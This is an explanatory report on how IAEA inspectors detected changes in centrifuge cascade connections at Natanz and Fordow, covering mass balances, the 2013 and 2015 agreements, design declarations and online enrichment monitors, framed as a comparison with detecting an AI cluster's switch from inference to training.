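# Detecting changes in centrifuge cascade connections at Natanz and Fordow, compared with detecting an AI inference cluster's switch to training

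## Centrifuge cascades and what reconnecting them changes

Uranium enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the isotopes only slightly. Operators join many of these machines by pipes into cascades, in which each step enriches the uranium a little further. An operator can change a plant's enrichment level (the percentage of its uranium that is uranium-235) by changing how the cascades connect, without changing the number of centrifuges. Such a change is a reconfiguration, and outsiders who want to know what a plant is making need a way to detect it. The public record is unusually detailed for Iran's plants at Natanz and Fordow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, reported on them every quarter and often described which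 cascades ran alone and which ran together.

AI clusters, which are large sets of chips that share work over a network, pose a similar problem. A cluster can run a finished AI model to answer users' requests (inference) or adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights (training). By reconfiguring the network and the software that assigns jobs to chips, an owner can switch a cluster from serving users to one large training job without changing the number of chips. An inspector who had correctly counted every centrifuge or chip would still not know what the machines were doing. Nuclear inspectors have worked on their version of the problem for decades. Some of their methods may have counterparts for clusters, while others may depend on something specific to uranium.

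### How a centrifuge separates isotopes

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that most power reactors split to produce energy. Oelrich and Barzashka write in *How a Centrifuge Works* that a typical commercial reactor needs uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a nuclear weapon needs 80 to 95%. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a centrifuge separates them by their difference in weight.

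A centrifuge needs a gas to separate uranium isotopes, and uranium is a metal. Plants therefore use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature but turns to vapour with moderate heating. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium, and it is less than 1% of the molecule's weight.

A centrifuge contains a tube, called the rotor, that spins about its long axis so fast that its surface moves well above the speed of sound. The spin pushes the gas towards the wall, where the molecules containing uranium-238 concentrate slightly more than the others. This alone separates very little, so designers add a slow circulation along the rotor's length by heating one end or placing a scoop in the gas. Gas near the wall drifts towards one end, and gas near the axis drifts towards the other. Because uranium-238 molecules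 spend slightly more time near the wall, they are carried towards one end slightly more than the others are, and the difference in concentration builds up along the tube. Fixed pipes at the axis draw off slightly enriched gas at one end and slightly depleted gas at the other.

### Why the machines form cascades

A single centrifuge handles very little gas and enriches it only slightly. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, describes how connecting centrifuges overcomes both limits. Centrifuges connected in parallel, all taking in the same gas, form a stage, which can handle more gas than one machine. Stages connected in series form a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas up to the next to be enriched further. The depleted gas still holds a useful amount of uranium-235, so each stage sends it back down. A stage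 in the middle of the cascade therefore takes in a mixture of enriched gas from below and depleted gas from above.

A simple cascade has three external streams. Feed goes in, product comes out at the top with a higher concentration of uranium-235 than the feed, and tails come out at the bottom with a lower concentration. At a commercial plant, steel cylinders carry all three. *Enrichment Process*, by the European company Urenco, describes heating a cylinder to release the feed, cooling the product and tails until they solidify in separate cylinders, and weighing every cylinder for the regulators and the IAEA.

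The three names describe positions in the piping, not enrichment levels. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in the spring of 2025 operators at Fordow collected tails of up to 5% uranium-235, about the level of finished reactor fuel. Operators at Natanz fed their cascades uranium of up to 2%, a level that Fordow also produced as tails.

A header is a shared pipe that carries gas to or from cascades, and a sub-header is a smaller pipe that distributes gas within one cascade. An interconnection is the piping that links one cascade's output to another's input. An operator can reconfigure a plant by changing the sub-headers within a cascade or the piping between cascades.

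Centrifuges raise concern about weapons because, as Oelrich and Barzashka point out, the same machines can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, and ["the only change required is how they are piped together into a cascade"]. A reactor needs a lot of uranium at low enrichment, while a bomb needs a little at high enrichment.

### The plants and the inspectors

Natanz has two enrichment plants. The larger one, the Fuel Enrichment Plant, has its centrifuges in underground halls. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, count more than 16,000 centrifuges there before the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, in a plant with room for over 50,000. Iran tested newer types of centrifuge at the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, which is partly above ground, and by 2025 it also ran full cascades there for production. The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a smaller, fortified site, entirely underground,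 that held about 3,000 centrifuges before the deal.

By June 2025 these three plants together had 125 full-sized cascades and over 20,000 centrifuges, according to the September 2025 issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The cascade counts in the May issue's table add up to 101 in the fuel plant, 16 at Fordow and eight in the pilot plant.

The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow are no longer working. Israel, and later the United States, attacked them between 13 and 24 June 2025. From satellite images, the IAEA judged that the fuel plant was extensively damaged, that the above-ground part of the pilot plant was destroyed, and that Fordow was probably very significantly damaged. Its inspectors had last entered Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant on 11 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report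 says* (2026) reports that Iran had still not let them return to the bombed sites in November 2026, and that the agency did not know the exact location of a fourth plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports new strikes on nuclear facilities in a further war that began in February 2026. First-hand evidence about cascade connections in Iran therefore stops in June 2025.

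The IAEA's basic task is to verify what a state declares about its nuclear material and facilities. A safeguards agreement, which is a standing treaty obligation, requires the state to make these declarations and let inspectors check them. The state describes each plant's design in a design information questionnaire (DIQ), which it must update when the plant changes. The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) added further limits and inspections. The IAEA verified compliance with the JCPOA but was not a party to it (IAEA, 2016).

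For enrichment plants in general, the IAEA's guide for plant designers names three kinds of cheating that inspectors must be able to detect: diverting uranium from the declared flow, running undeclared feed through the plant to make extra product at the normal enrichment level, and enriching above the declared maximum. Reconfiguration matters most for the third, so the guide lists any rearrangement of the declared process piping among the things inspectors look for in a cascade hall.

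### Side by side or in sequence

When two identical cascades, A and B, are connected in parallel, they draw on the same feed and deliver the same product, and the plant makes twice as much as it would with one cascade. This is a normal commercial arrangement. A safety report on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a plant whose halls each contain several cascades in parallel, with a single product enrichment level at any one time.

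When cascades A and B are connected in sequence, A's product becomes B's feed. This reaches a higher enrichment level because each cascade multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. For illustration, if each cascade doubled the ratio, natural uranium would enter A at 0.71% uranium-235, leave at about 1.4%, and then leave B at about 2.8%. The same two cascades side by side would produce only 1.4% material, though far more of it.

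Feeding only A's product into B raises the enrichment level but yields less material, because most of the gas that enters A leaves as tails. An operator can switch from one arrangement to the other with the same set of machines.

In May 2025, Fordow had both arrangements in one building. Five cascades worked independently, enriching natural uranium to as much as 5%. Others worked as interconnected pairs, some producing uranium enriched up to 20% and one pair up to 60%. Whether cascades are interconnected does not by itself show how highly they enrich uranium. In July 2022, for example, a single cascade at Fordow was producing uranium enriched up to 20% from feed already at 5%. The enrichment level depends on the feed, how the gas moves and how the cascades connect, so an inspector needs to know all three to understand what a plant is doing.

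### A mass balance

Nuclear accountants begin with the simpler fact that uranium entering a plant must either come out or stay inside. F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and tails (W for waste), and x, y and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. In steady operation, when no uranium is building up in the pipes, two equations hold.

F = P + W (all uranium)

F·x = P·y + W·w (uranium-235 only)

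Replacing W by F − P in the equation for uranium-235 and collecting terms gives the feed needed for each unit of product:

F/P = (y − w)/(x − w)

Whitaker calculates this for ordinary reactor fuel. Enriching natural uranium from 0.71% to 3%, with tails at 0.25%, takes 5.98 kg of feed for each kilogram of product and leaves 4.98 kg of tails.

With feed at 5%, product at 60% and tails at an assumed 2%, the ratio of feed to product is (60 − 2)/(5 − 2), or 58/3. Each kilogram of product therefore needs about 19.3 kg of feed and leaves about 18.3 kg of tails. The feed contains about 0.97 kg of uranium-235, of which 0.60 kg leaves in the product and 0.37 kg in the tails. The feed needed depends heavily on the assumed tails, falling to 14.75 kg if they are at 1% instead of 2%.

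Neither equation has a term for the number of cascades, or for whether one feeds another. Whitaker notes that they apply equally to one machine, one stage or a whole cascade, and they also apply to a group of cascades. Two plants with different piping could both take in 19.3 kg at 5%, deliver 1 kg at 60% and put 18.3 kg of 2% tails into storage. Someone who weighed and sampled every cylinder at the entrance and exit would record the same figures for both, so these measurements do not necessarily reveal a plant's layout.

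According to the IAEA, the pilot plant at Natanz fed 439.1 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 5% into three cascades, two of them interconnected, between 8 February and 16 May 2025. The cascades produced 19.2 kg at up to 60%, 166.6 kg at up to 5% and 253.3 kg at up to 2%. These outputs sum to exactly 439.1 kg. Independent weighings would probably not match the feed so closely, so perhaps the operator obtained one of the figures by subtraction. The IAEA had verified the 60% quantity itself and took the rest from Iran's estimates. The plant used about 22.9 kg of feed per kilogram of 60% product, more than in the worked example, largely because so much of the uranium came out at up to 5%. An accountant might guess from the three outputs that more than one cascade was at work, but could not tell which cascade fed which. Inspectors established that by looking at the cascades on site.

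These published figures are too imprecise to balance the uranium-235, because "up to 5%" is a ceiling and the true level may be lower. If every stream had been at its ceiling, the outputs would have held about 13% more uranium-235 than the feed, which is impossible. Even with measured levels, the totals never match exactly, because scales and samples have errors and a little uranium stays in the equipment as deposits. Inspectors handle this by auditing stocks, records and receipts and looking for missing material that exceeds the known measurement uncertainty, according to Physics Today's *Experts say Iran nuclear agreement is sufficiently verifiable* (2015).

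End measurements can still reveal a reconfiguration. If the new arrangement changes the enrichment level of the product or tails, samples from the cylinders will differ. A change in the production rate is another clue. At some plants, the IAEA also compares the declared balances with the plant's designed capacity for separative work, a measure of how much separation a set of machines can do. A large mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not show which pipes, if any, had been reconnected.

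Detection also depends on whether one measures the feed or the product. On 5 December 2024, Iran began feeding 20% uranium, instead of 5%, into the two Fordow cascades that made 60% product. The product stayed at 60%, but the rate of production rose significantly. A product sample alone would have shown the same enrichment before and after the change.

### What a reconfiguration alters and what it leaves alone

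| Feature of the plant | After a reconfiguration |
|---|---|
| Pipes and valves | Different routes for the gas, between cascades or inside one |
| Flows and pressures | Different in at least some pipes |
| Intermediate enrichment | Different levels partway through the plant, for example in a pipe between two cascades |
| Declared feed and product levels | Possibly the same |
| Number of machines | The same |
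| Total uranium, in against out | Still in balance |

Reconnecting a cascade can leave little physical trace if the plant already has the necessary pipes and valves, because the operator may only need to turn a few valves. Cutting and welding pipe takes longer and leaves visible evidence. The IAEA's guide for designers notes that flexibility may help the operator but makes the operating configuration harder to verify. It recommends that header pipes passing through places inspectors cannot reach should be continuous, with no valves and no means of adding or withdrawing gas, and that any access panels should have sensors that report when they are opened.

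Iran built in flexibility at both scales. The July 2022 cascade at Fordow had what the IAEA called modified sub-headers. Dawn's *Iran escalates enrichment at underground Fordow N-plant, says IAEA* explained that these let Iran switch between enrichment levels more quickly and easily. Iran had to tell the agency about any such switch, but Dawn noted that an unannounced one might go undetected for some time because inspectors verified the product only after a delay. The IAEA found the cascade operating as declared that July, but in January 2023 its inspectors discovered an undeclared change at the same plant.

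In November 2024 Iran told the IAEA that six new production lines at the pilot plant would be able to run either as independent cascades or as interconnected pairs. The declared product was uranium enriched to up to 5% in either arrangement. When inspectors visited on 27 May 2025, two of the six lines were operating, both independently. Connecting the two would not have changed the declared feed or product levels.

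## What the agreements and declarations said about cascade connections

To tell whether a pipe joining two cascades is a violation, an inspector needs a record of how those cascades should be connected. For Iran, that record included the limits on cascade connections it accepted in agreements with other governments in 2013 and 2015. It also included the description of each plant's arrangement that Iran's safeguards agreement required it to give the IAEA, with notice before any change. This duty to inform the IAEA did not prohibit any connection, so a properly declared interconnection could satisfy the safeguards agreement and still breach the 2015 deal.

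### The interim agreement of 2013

On 24 November 2013, Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), a six-month, renewable arrangement for the period while they negotiated a longer deal. Its rule on cascade connections, in a footnote about Fordow, is "No interconnections between cascades." In the same footnote, Iran also agreed to stop enriching above 5% in the four cascades then working at Fordow and to leave the other 12 without UF6. The footnote on the larger plant at Natanz limited which centrifuges Iran could install and feed, but had no rule on interconnections.

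Iran had been making 20% enriched uranium by feeding 5% enriched uranium into interconnected cascades at Fordow and into two interconnected cascades, numbered 1 and 6, at the pilot plant at Natanz. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014), Iran stopped interconnecting the cascades at both sites and switched them to natural uranium on 20 January 2014, when the interim agreement took effect. On the same day, the IAEA added containment and surveillance measures (devices such as seals and cameras) to confirm that the cascades were separate. The IAEA did not specify which devices it used or where it put them.

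Fordow's output changed at once, although the plant still had 2,710 centrifuges. By 20 January, Iran had fed 1,806 kg of UF6 enriched to up to 5% into the cascades there and produced 245.9 kg at up to 20%. Over the next 20 days it fed in 144 kg of natural UF6 and produced 15.8 kg at up to 5%. Iran updated parts of Fordow's DIQ to reflect the change on 8 February, nearly three weeks after making it, and described the measures as temporary. In its report, the IAEA did not complain about the delay, presumably because everyone had known since November that the change was coming.

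The footnote did not clearly require Iran to dismantle any connections, as the New Paradigms Forum's *The “Interim” Iranian Nuclear Deal* objected. The IAEA's confirmations concerned how Iran ran the cascades. Its *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (March 2014) confirmed that Iran had not operated cascades "in an interconnected configuration" at any declared facility since 20 January. Iran could have met that standard by closing valves. The connecting pipes at Fordow probably stayed in place, because in 2015 the negotiators wrote their removal into the next agreement.

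If the pipes were still there, Iran could have rejoined the cascades quickly, so inspectors had to keep checking. The interim agreement let them enter Natanz and Fordow every day to collect surveillance records. Kimball's *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal* (2014) reported that daily inspections had begun by 20 January. The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) put the cost of verifying the whole agreement at about 6 million euros for six months. The agency needed more visits, equipment and sample analysis than before.

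### The 2015 deal: taking the pipes away

In Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran agreed to remove or disable much of the equipment it would need to reconnect cascades. The negotiators therefore relied less on monitoring.

The most drastic measures were at Fordow, which had 16 cascades in two wings. Under paragraph 45, Iran would not enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years. Under paragraph 48, it would remove the centrifuges, the UF6 pipework (including sub-headers and valves) and the gas feed and withdrawal stations from one wing, and later the cabling and the blocks on which the centrifuges stood. Under paragraph 47, it would remove two cascades and their pipework from the other wing, leaving six cascades with 1,044 centrifuges.

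Two of those six had never held UF6, and Iran was to convert them with Russia to produce stable isotopes, which are not radioactive. Iran would disconnect them from the main feed header and put most of their UF6 pipework into storage. The other four were the cascades that Iran could most easily have returned to enrichment. Under paragraph 46.2 they could keep all their infrastructure "except for pipework that enables crossover tandem connections". Annex I does not define the phrase, but it appears to mean the pipes that let gas cross from one cascade to another so that the two work in sequence.

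Iran agreed in paragraph 41 to disable the pilot plant's cascades 1 and 6, which it had interconnected until January 2014 to make uranium enriched to 20%. It would remove cascade 6's UF6 pipework, sub-headers and valves. Cascade 1 would stay in place, but Iran would remove its rotors and inject epoxy resin into its sub-headers and its feed, product and tails pipes.

Iran could still test newer centrifuges with uranium at the pilot plant. For ten years, under paragraph 39, it would recombine the enriched and depleted streams from cascades of two newer types, the IR-6 and IR-8, through welded pipes on the main withdrawal headers. The recombined gas would have the same enrichment level as the gas fed in, and Iran could not start collecting enriched product without visibly cutting into the pipes. Iran already recombined the streams from its research machines. Between late October 2013 and early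 February 2014, it fed those machines about 430 kg of natural UF6 and withdrew no enriched uranium.

Iran would keep enriching uranium to up to 3.67% at the main Natanz plant, so the working cascades had to keep their pipes. Paragraph 27 limited Iran for ten years to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first production model, in at most 30 cascades "in their current configurations". The plant had 90 IR-1 cascades in February 2014. Under paragraph 29.2, Iran would store the excess cascades' pipework, sub-headers, valves and pressure sensors, along with the inverters that powered their motors. The deal depended on a rule about how Iran connected the remaining 30 cascades, and on inspectors knowing what the "current configurations" were. Annex I contains no drawing or definition of these configurations, so inspectors would have had to rely on the DIQ and on what they had seen in the halls.

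Removing the pipes made reconnection easier to detect. Under the interim agreement, inspectors had to notice whether gas was passing between cascades that were ready to enrich. Under the JCPOA, Iran would have had to fetch or make pipework, install it, and bring uranium into a building that was supposed to hold none before it could enrich in connected cascades at Fordow. Inspectors would have had several chances to notice this work, because the IAEA could continuously monitor the stored equipment under paragraph 70 and ask for daily access to Fordow and Natanz under paragraphs 51 and 71. The IAEA would also establish how much uranium remained at Fordow from earlier operations, so that inspectors could tell old residue from new material.

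The weakness of this approach was that Iran kept almost everything it removed. Most of the equipment went to another hall at Natanz, and the epoxy measure covered only one cascade. The limits were also to expire 10 or 15 years after the deal took effect. Removal meant that Iran would need time to reinstall the equipment and that inspectors would have warning, but the warning depended on Iran continuing to let them watch the stored equipment.

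### How the deal came apart

- January 2016: The JCPOA's limits took effect. On the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the requirements of the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran ended.
- May 2018: President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal.
- November 2019: Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, about 11 years before paragraph 45 would have allowed it.
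- 23 February 2021: Iran stopped carrying out eight groups of JCPOA measures, which the IAEA (2021) listed. They included the monitoring of enrichment, the use of online enrichment monitors and electronic seals, and a reporting rule called Modified Code 3.1.
- August 2025: France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked "snapback", a mechanism in the deal for restoring the earlier UN resolutions.
- 18 October 2025: In Iran's view, the deal reached its scheduled end.

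In a statement carried by its state news agency, IRNA (2024), Iran argued that paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal's main text legally allowed it to stop performing its commitments because the United States had withdrawn unlawfully and the European parties had not met their own commitments. The text gives this argument some support, because it includes Iran's warning that it would treat reinstated sanctions as grounds to stop performing "in whole or in part".

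The three European governments invoked snapback because they considered Iran in violation, and the Congressional Research Service treats the old UN requirements as back in force. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called the move "legally baseless" in remarks reported by Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that a party cannot hold others to their commitments if it has not honoured its own.

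The change in 2021 mattered more to inspectors than the formal end in 2025. An IAEA report circulated by the UN Security Council (2024) lists daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow among the activities the agency could no longer carry out. The IAEA had also lost the right to monitor the stored pipework continuously. The ordinary safeguards system remained, but it has no rule against interconnecting cascades.

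### The duty to declare a change

Iran's safeguards agreement came into force on 15 May 1974 and lasts as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In February 2021, two days before the halt, Iran agreed with the IAEA to keep implementing the safeguards agreement "fully and without limitation".

The agreement requires Iran to supply design information for every nuclear facility. Under Article 43, this includes the general arrangement of the plant and the "form, location and flow of nuclear material". In a cascade hall, the flow is the route the gas takes through the pipes. Iran supplies the information in the DIQ, and under Article 46 the IAEA uses it to decide where to take measurements and put seals and cameras. An instrument on a particular pipe may be of little use once the gas takes another route.

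Article 45 requires Iran to report any modification "relevant for safeguards purposes" before making it. Iran must give notice "sufficiently in advance for the safeguards procedures to be adjusted when necessary", so the deadline depends on how much the IAEA would have to change, not on a fixed number of days. The article leaves room for argument about which modifications are relevant and how much notice is enough, but an operator who gives no notice misses the deadline if the IAEA needed to adjust anything.

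The IAEA checks a declaration in two steps. In a design information examination, its staff study the declared design and consider whether their existing measurements and devices would still work. In a design information verification, inspectors go to the plant and compare it with the declaration. Article 48 gives them the right to do this, in cooperation with the Iranian government.

In November 2022, Iran updated Fordow's DIQ to add a new mode of operation for two cascades of 166 IR-6 centrifuges each. The two had previously run separately, according to the IAEA's *Cascade Interconnection Change at Fordow* (2023). Under the new mode, they could run as an interconnected pair, taking in uranium enriched to up to 5% and producing uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors verified on 22 November that Iran was using them this way. The updated DIQ was the baseline for these two cascades when inspectors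 arrived at Fordow in January 2023.

A design information questionnaire (DIQ) can be a loose baseline because it may cover several arrangements, as with the pilot plant's six new production lines. At Fordow, Iran added the November 2022 mode to the ones it had already declared. The more arrangements an operator declares, the less an inspector can conclude from finding that the pipes match one of them. Declarations can also change repeatedly. By February 2014, Iran had submitted an original DIQ for Fordow and three revisions, in which it stated different purposes for the plant, and the IAEA still wanted more information.

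Since the attacks of June 2025, Iran and the IAEA have disagreed about the safeguards agreement itself. Iran passed a law on 2 July 2025 suspending cooperation, and by that September the IAEA had received no updated DIQs since 13 June (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA (2026) restated its position that nobody can suspend the agreement under any circumstances. According to a later IAEA (2026) report, Iran replied in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", an argument it was not making in January 2023.

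### The dispute over Modified Code 3.1

The safeguards agreement leaves detailed procedures to separate documents called Subsidiary Arrangements. Code 3.1 of these documents sets deadlines for design information. Its modified version appears in the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (1974), a model text with later revisions. It requires a state to send preliminary information on a new plant as soon as it decides to build, and a completed DIQ at least 180 days before construction starts. The state must inform the IAEA of a significant change to an existing plant as soon as it decides on the change, and send details of the finished work as soon as possible afterwards. It need not report lesser changes until the first routine inventory report after the work is complete.

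Article 45's deadline is counted back from the change, while Modified Code 3.1's is counted from the decision to make it. The difference matters a lot for a new plant, because years can pass between the decision to build and the arrival of uranium. But if the connecting pipe between two cascades is already in place, an operator might decide on a change and make it the same day, in which case Modified Code 3.1 would add little to Article 45. It would add more if Iran planned a reconnection weeks ahead, because Iran would have to report it at the planning stage.

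The IAEA's Board of Governors had asked for the modified rule in 1992, and Iran agreed to it in February 2003. According to the IAEA (2003), Iran's acceptance covered both new plants and changes to existing ones. In March 2007 Iran told the agency that it had suspended the rule. The IAEA answered that Iran could not do so alone. Under Article 39, both sides must agree to any change to the Subsidiary Arrangements, and the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending them. The agency also cited Security Council Resolution 1929 (2010) as a reason the rule bound Iran.

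Iran promised in the JCPOA to implement the modified rule fully, but it stopped again in 2021. It classed the rule among the deal's "voluntary transparency measures", by which it no longer considered itself bound. The deal's wording gives this view some support, since it lists the promise among steps that the parties called voluntary. But Iran had accepted the rule 12 years before the deal, and in paragraph 65 of Annex I it promised to apply the rule for "as long as the Safeguards Agreement remains in force". That is hard to reconcile with a commitment that would lapse with the JCPOA.

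The IAEA's reading of the texts is therefore the stronger one. Its Board called Modified Code 3.1 "a legal obligation for Iran" in a June 2024 resolution quoted in IAEA (2025). However, one of the agency's earlier reasons, resolution 1929, did not apply at the time of the change at Fordow in January 2023. The resolution's requirements had ended in January 2016, and the European governments did not move to restore them until 2025. In January 2023, the case for Modified Code 3.1 rested mainly on Article 39.

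### The rules in force in January 2023

Iran also accepted that inspectors could arrive without notice. Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol* reports that in 2021 Iran's envoy said unannounced inspections were part of the safeguards agreement and that Iran would honour it. The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

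| Duty | Iran's position in January 2023 | Position of the IAEA or the deal's European parties |
|---|---|---|
| JCPOA limits on cascades and on enrichment at Fordow | No longer performing them, because of the US withdrawal | The European parties considered Iran in violation |
| Daily access and continuous monitoring under the JCPOA | Stopped in February 2021 | The IAEA said the loss seriously affected its work |
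| Modified Code 3.1 | Stopped in February 2021 as a JCPOA measure | The IAEA considered it binding |
| Article 45, on advance notice of relevant modifications | In force, as part of the safeguards agreement | In force |
| Unannounced inspections | In force, as part of the safeguards agreement | In force |

When the IAEA wrote to Iran about the Fordow cascades on 23 January 2023, it cited Article 45 and so avoided the dispute over Modified Code 3.1. The IAEA objected that Iran had changed the interconnection between the two cascades without first declaring the new arrangement. Article 45 did not prohibit Iran from interconnecting the cascades or from enriching uranium to 60% in them.

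## Online enrichment monitors: how they work and what tests have shown

Inspectors can learn from a declaration how a plant is supposed to run, but they are in the cascade hall only some of the time. An online enrichment monitor (OLEM) runs day and night, which partly makes up for their absence. It combines a gamma-ray detector with pressure and temperature sensors on a process pipe, and a small computer calculates the enrichment level of the gas flowing past. The IAEA used these monitors at Natanz from January 2016, as Iran had agreed in the 2015 deal. They can detect some reconfigurations of the cascades, but others need not affect anything they measure.

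### From gamma rays to an enrichment level

When an atom of uranium-235 decays, it often emits a gamma ray with an energy of 186 keV (thousand electronvolts), which is characteristic of that isotope. The OLEM detects these rays with a sodium iodide crystal. A gamma ray that hits the crystal produces a flash of light whose brightness depends on the ray's energy, so the electronics can pick out the rays near 186 keV. A collimator, which is a metal shield with an opening, limits the detector's view to one stretch of pipe.

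The count rate alone is ambiguous. According to NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), an explanation by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the number of gamma rays is proportional both to the enrichment level and to the amount of gas in the pipe. Twice as many counts could mean gas that is twice as enriched, or simply twice as much gas. The monitor therefore needs the density of the gas. At the low pressures inside an enrichment plant, UF6 behaves almost like an ideal gas, whose density is proportional to its pressure divided by its temperature. This gives the relation:

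enrichment = k × (net count rate) / (P/T)

- Enrichment is the percentage of the uranium, by weight, that is uranium-235.
- The net count rate is the number of counts per second from the gas alone, after subtracting counts from everything else in view.
- P is the pressure of the gas.
- T is its temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero.
- k is a calibration constant, which engineers usually find by measuring gas of known enrichment.

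The value of k depends on the detector, the collimator and the pipe. A wider pipe holds more gas and a thicker wall absorbs more gamma rays, so engineers have to determine k for each kind of pipe. *Benchmark Gamma Spectroscopy Measurements of Uranium Hexafluoride in Aluminmum Pipe*, for example, describes how researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States calibrated a sodium iodide detector for 4-inch and 8-inch aluminium pipes.

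Suppose a calibrated monitor reads 3.67%, the JCPOA's enrichment limit. If the net count rate then rises by 30% while the ratio of gas pressure to temperature (P/T) stays constant, the reading rises to 3.67% × 1.30, or about 4.8%. If P/T also rises by 30%, the reading correctly stays at 3.67%, because the pipe holds more gas at the same enrichment level.

### Subtracting the deposits

Some of the uranium the detector measures is in a solid layer on the pipe wall. This layer consists of uranium compounds that form when UF6 gas reacts with traces of moisture and with oxides on the wall. The uranium-235 in the layer emits the same 186 keV gamma rays as the gas.

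Deposits in the pipe can cause large errors. Smith, Jarman and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-line Enrichment Monitor*, considered gas enriched to 3.0% at a pressure of 40 Torr (about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure) in a pipe with a heavy deposit. The detector would record about 35 counts per second, about 10 of them from the deposit. Attributing all 35 to the gas would give an enrichment of 4.2%, falsely indicating that a plant limited to 3.67% had exceeded its limit.

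OLEM uses pressure changes that occur in normal operation to separate the gas signal from the deposit signal, since only the gas signal grows with pressure. At many modern plants, the pressure in the header falls sharply when the operator attaches a cold, empty cylinder to collect product or tails, then climbs as the cylinder fills. In Smith and colleagues' example, it climbed from 10 to 50 Torr over about ten hours.

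With the same gas and deposit, and ignoring changes in temperature, the detector would record about 16.25 counts per second at 10 Torr and 41.25 at 50 Torr. The rate rises by 25 counts per second over 40 Torr, or 0.625 per Torr. A line through these two points reaches zero pressure, where there would be no gas, at 16.25 − 6.25 = 10 counts per second, which come from the deposit. The software fits a line to dozens of measurements in the same way, using gas density instead of pressure. The slope of the line gives the enrichment level, and its value at zero density gives the background.

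This method needs little information from the operator, which helps inspectors check the operator's figures independently. It assumes that the enrichment level stays constant while the pressure changes, and it works poorly at plants where the pressure hardly varies.

### The earlier instruments

The IAEA had used two other instruments on cascade pipes before OLEM. The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), developed in the United Kingdom, was used only to confirm that a cascade was producing low-enriched uranium (enriched to below 20%). Like OLEM, it counted 186 keV gamma rays, but it measured the amount of gas by shining X-rays from a radioactive source through the pipe and measuring how much the gas absorbed. The source weakened over time and needed replacing.

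Urenco tested CEMO at its plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands. Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994), in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, describe eight detectors that ran at Capenhurst from July 1992, one on the product pipe of each of eight cascades. They reliably confirmed low-enriched production and recorded when gas stopped flowing. But on one new cascade, the deposit signal grew to more than twice the gas signal, and the calibration had to change. Such an error was tolerable because CEMO only had to distinguish roughly 4% enrichment from 20%, but it would matter much more in an instrument that had to distinguish 3.67% from 4%.

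Inspectors operated the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) during visits. Its germanium detector separates gamma-ray energies much more sharply than sodium iodide but needs cooling. In *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (1999), Kerr, Close and colleagues report its use from December 1997 to October 1998 at an Ohio plant that was diluting weapons-usable uranium to low-enriched uranium. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment technology than centrifuges, but the measurement was the same in principle.

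CHEM's average reading for the low-enriched product was 7.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.7 percentage points, so there was no real chance that the product was above 20%. CHEM did less well as a precise gauge. More than a third of the plant's own figures fell outside its error bars, although Kerr and colleagues point out that the plant had not always taken its samples at the same place and time as CHEM's measurements. Pipes hotter than 85 °C also degraded the detector, which went back to its manufacturer twice during the experiment and was missing for several inspections. One of the faulty measurements on the highly enriched feed pipe gave an enrichment of 611%.

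*On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014) reports that the new monitor drew on lessons from both instruments. OLEM has no radioactive source, and its detector needs no special cooling. CEMO at Capenhurst sat on the outlet of a single cascade, where the gas pressure was at most a few Torr. OLEM sits further downstream, on a header that combines the output of several cascades, usually after a pump has raised the pressure to tens of Torr. The higher pressure puts more gas in the pipe, which makes the gas signal stronger relative to the signal from the deposit.

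Cost was another reason for the move. Smith and colleagues describe a large plant as having perhaps six to ten units of about ten cascades each. Monitoring every cascade would take 60 to 100 instruments, compared with six to ten for monitoring each unit's product header. But header readings are less informative about cascade connections, because each one is an average over all the cascades feeding the header.

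### Measured accuracy

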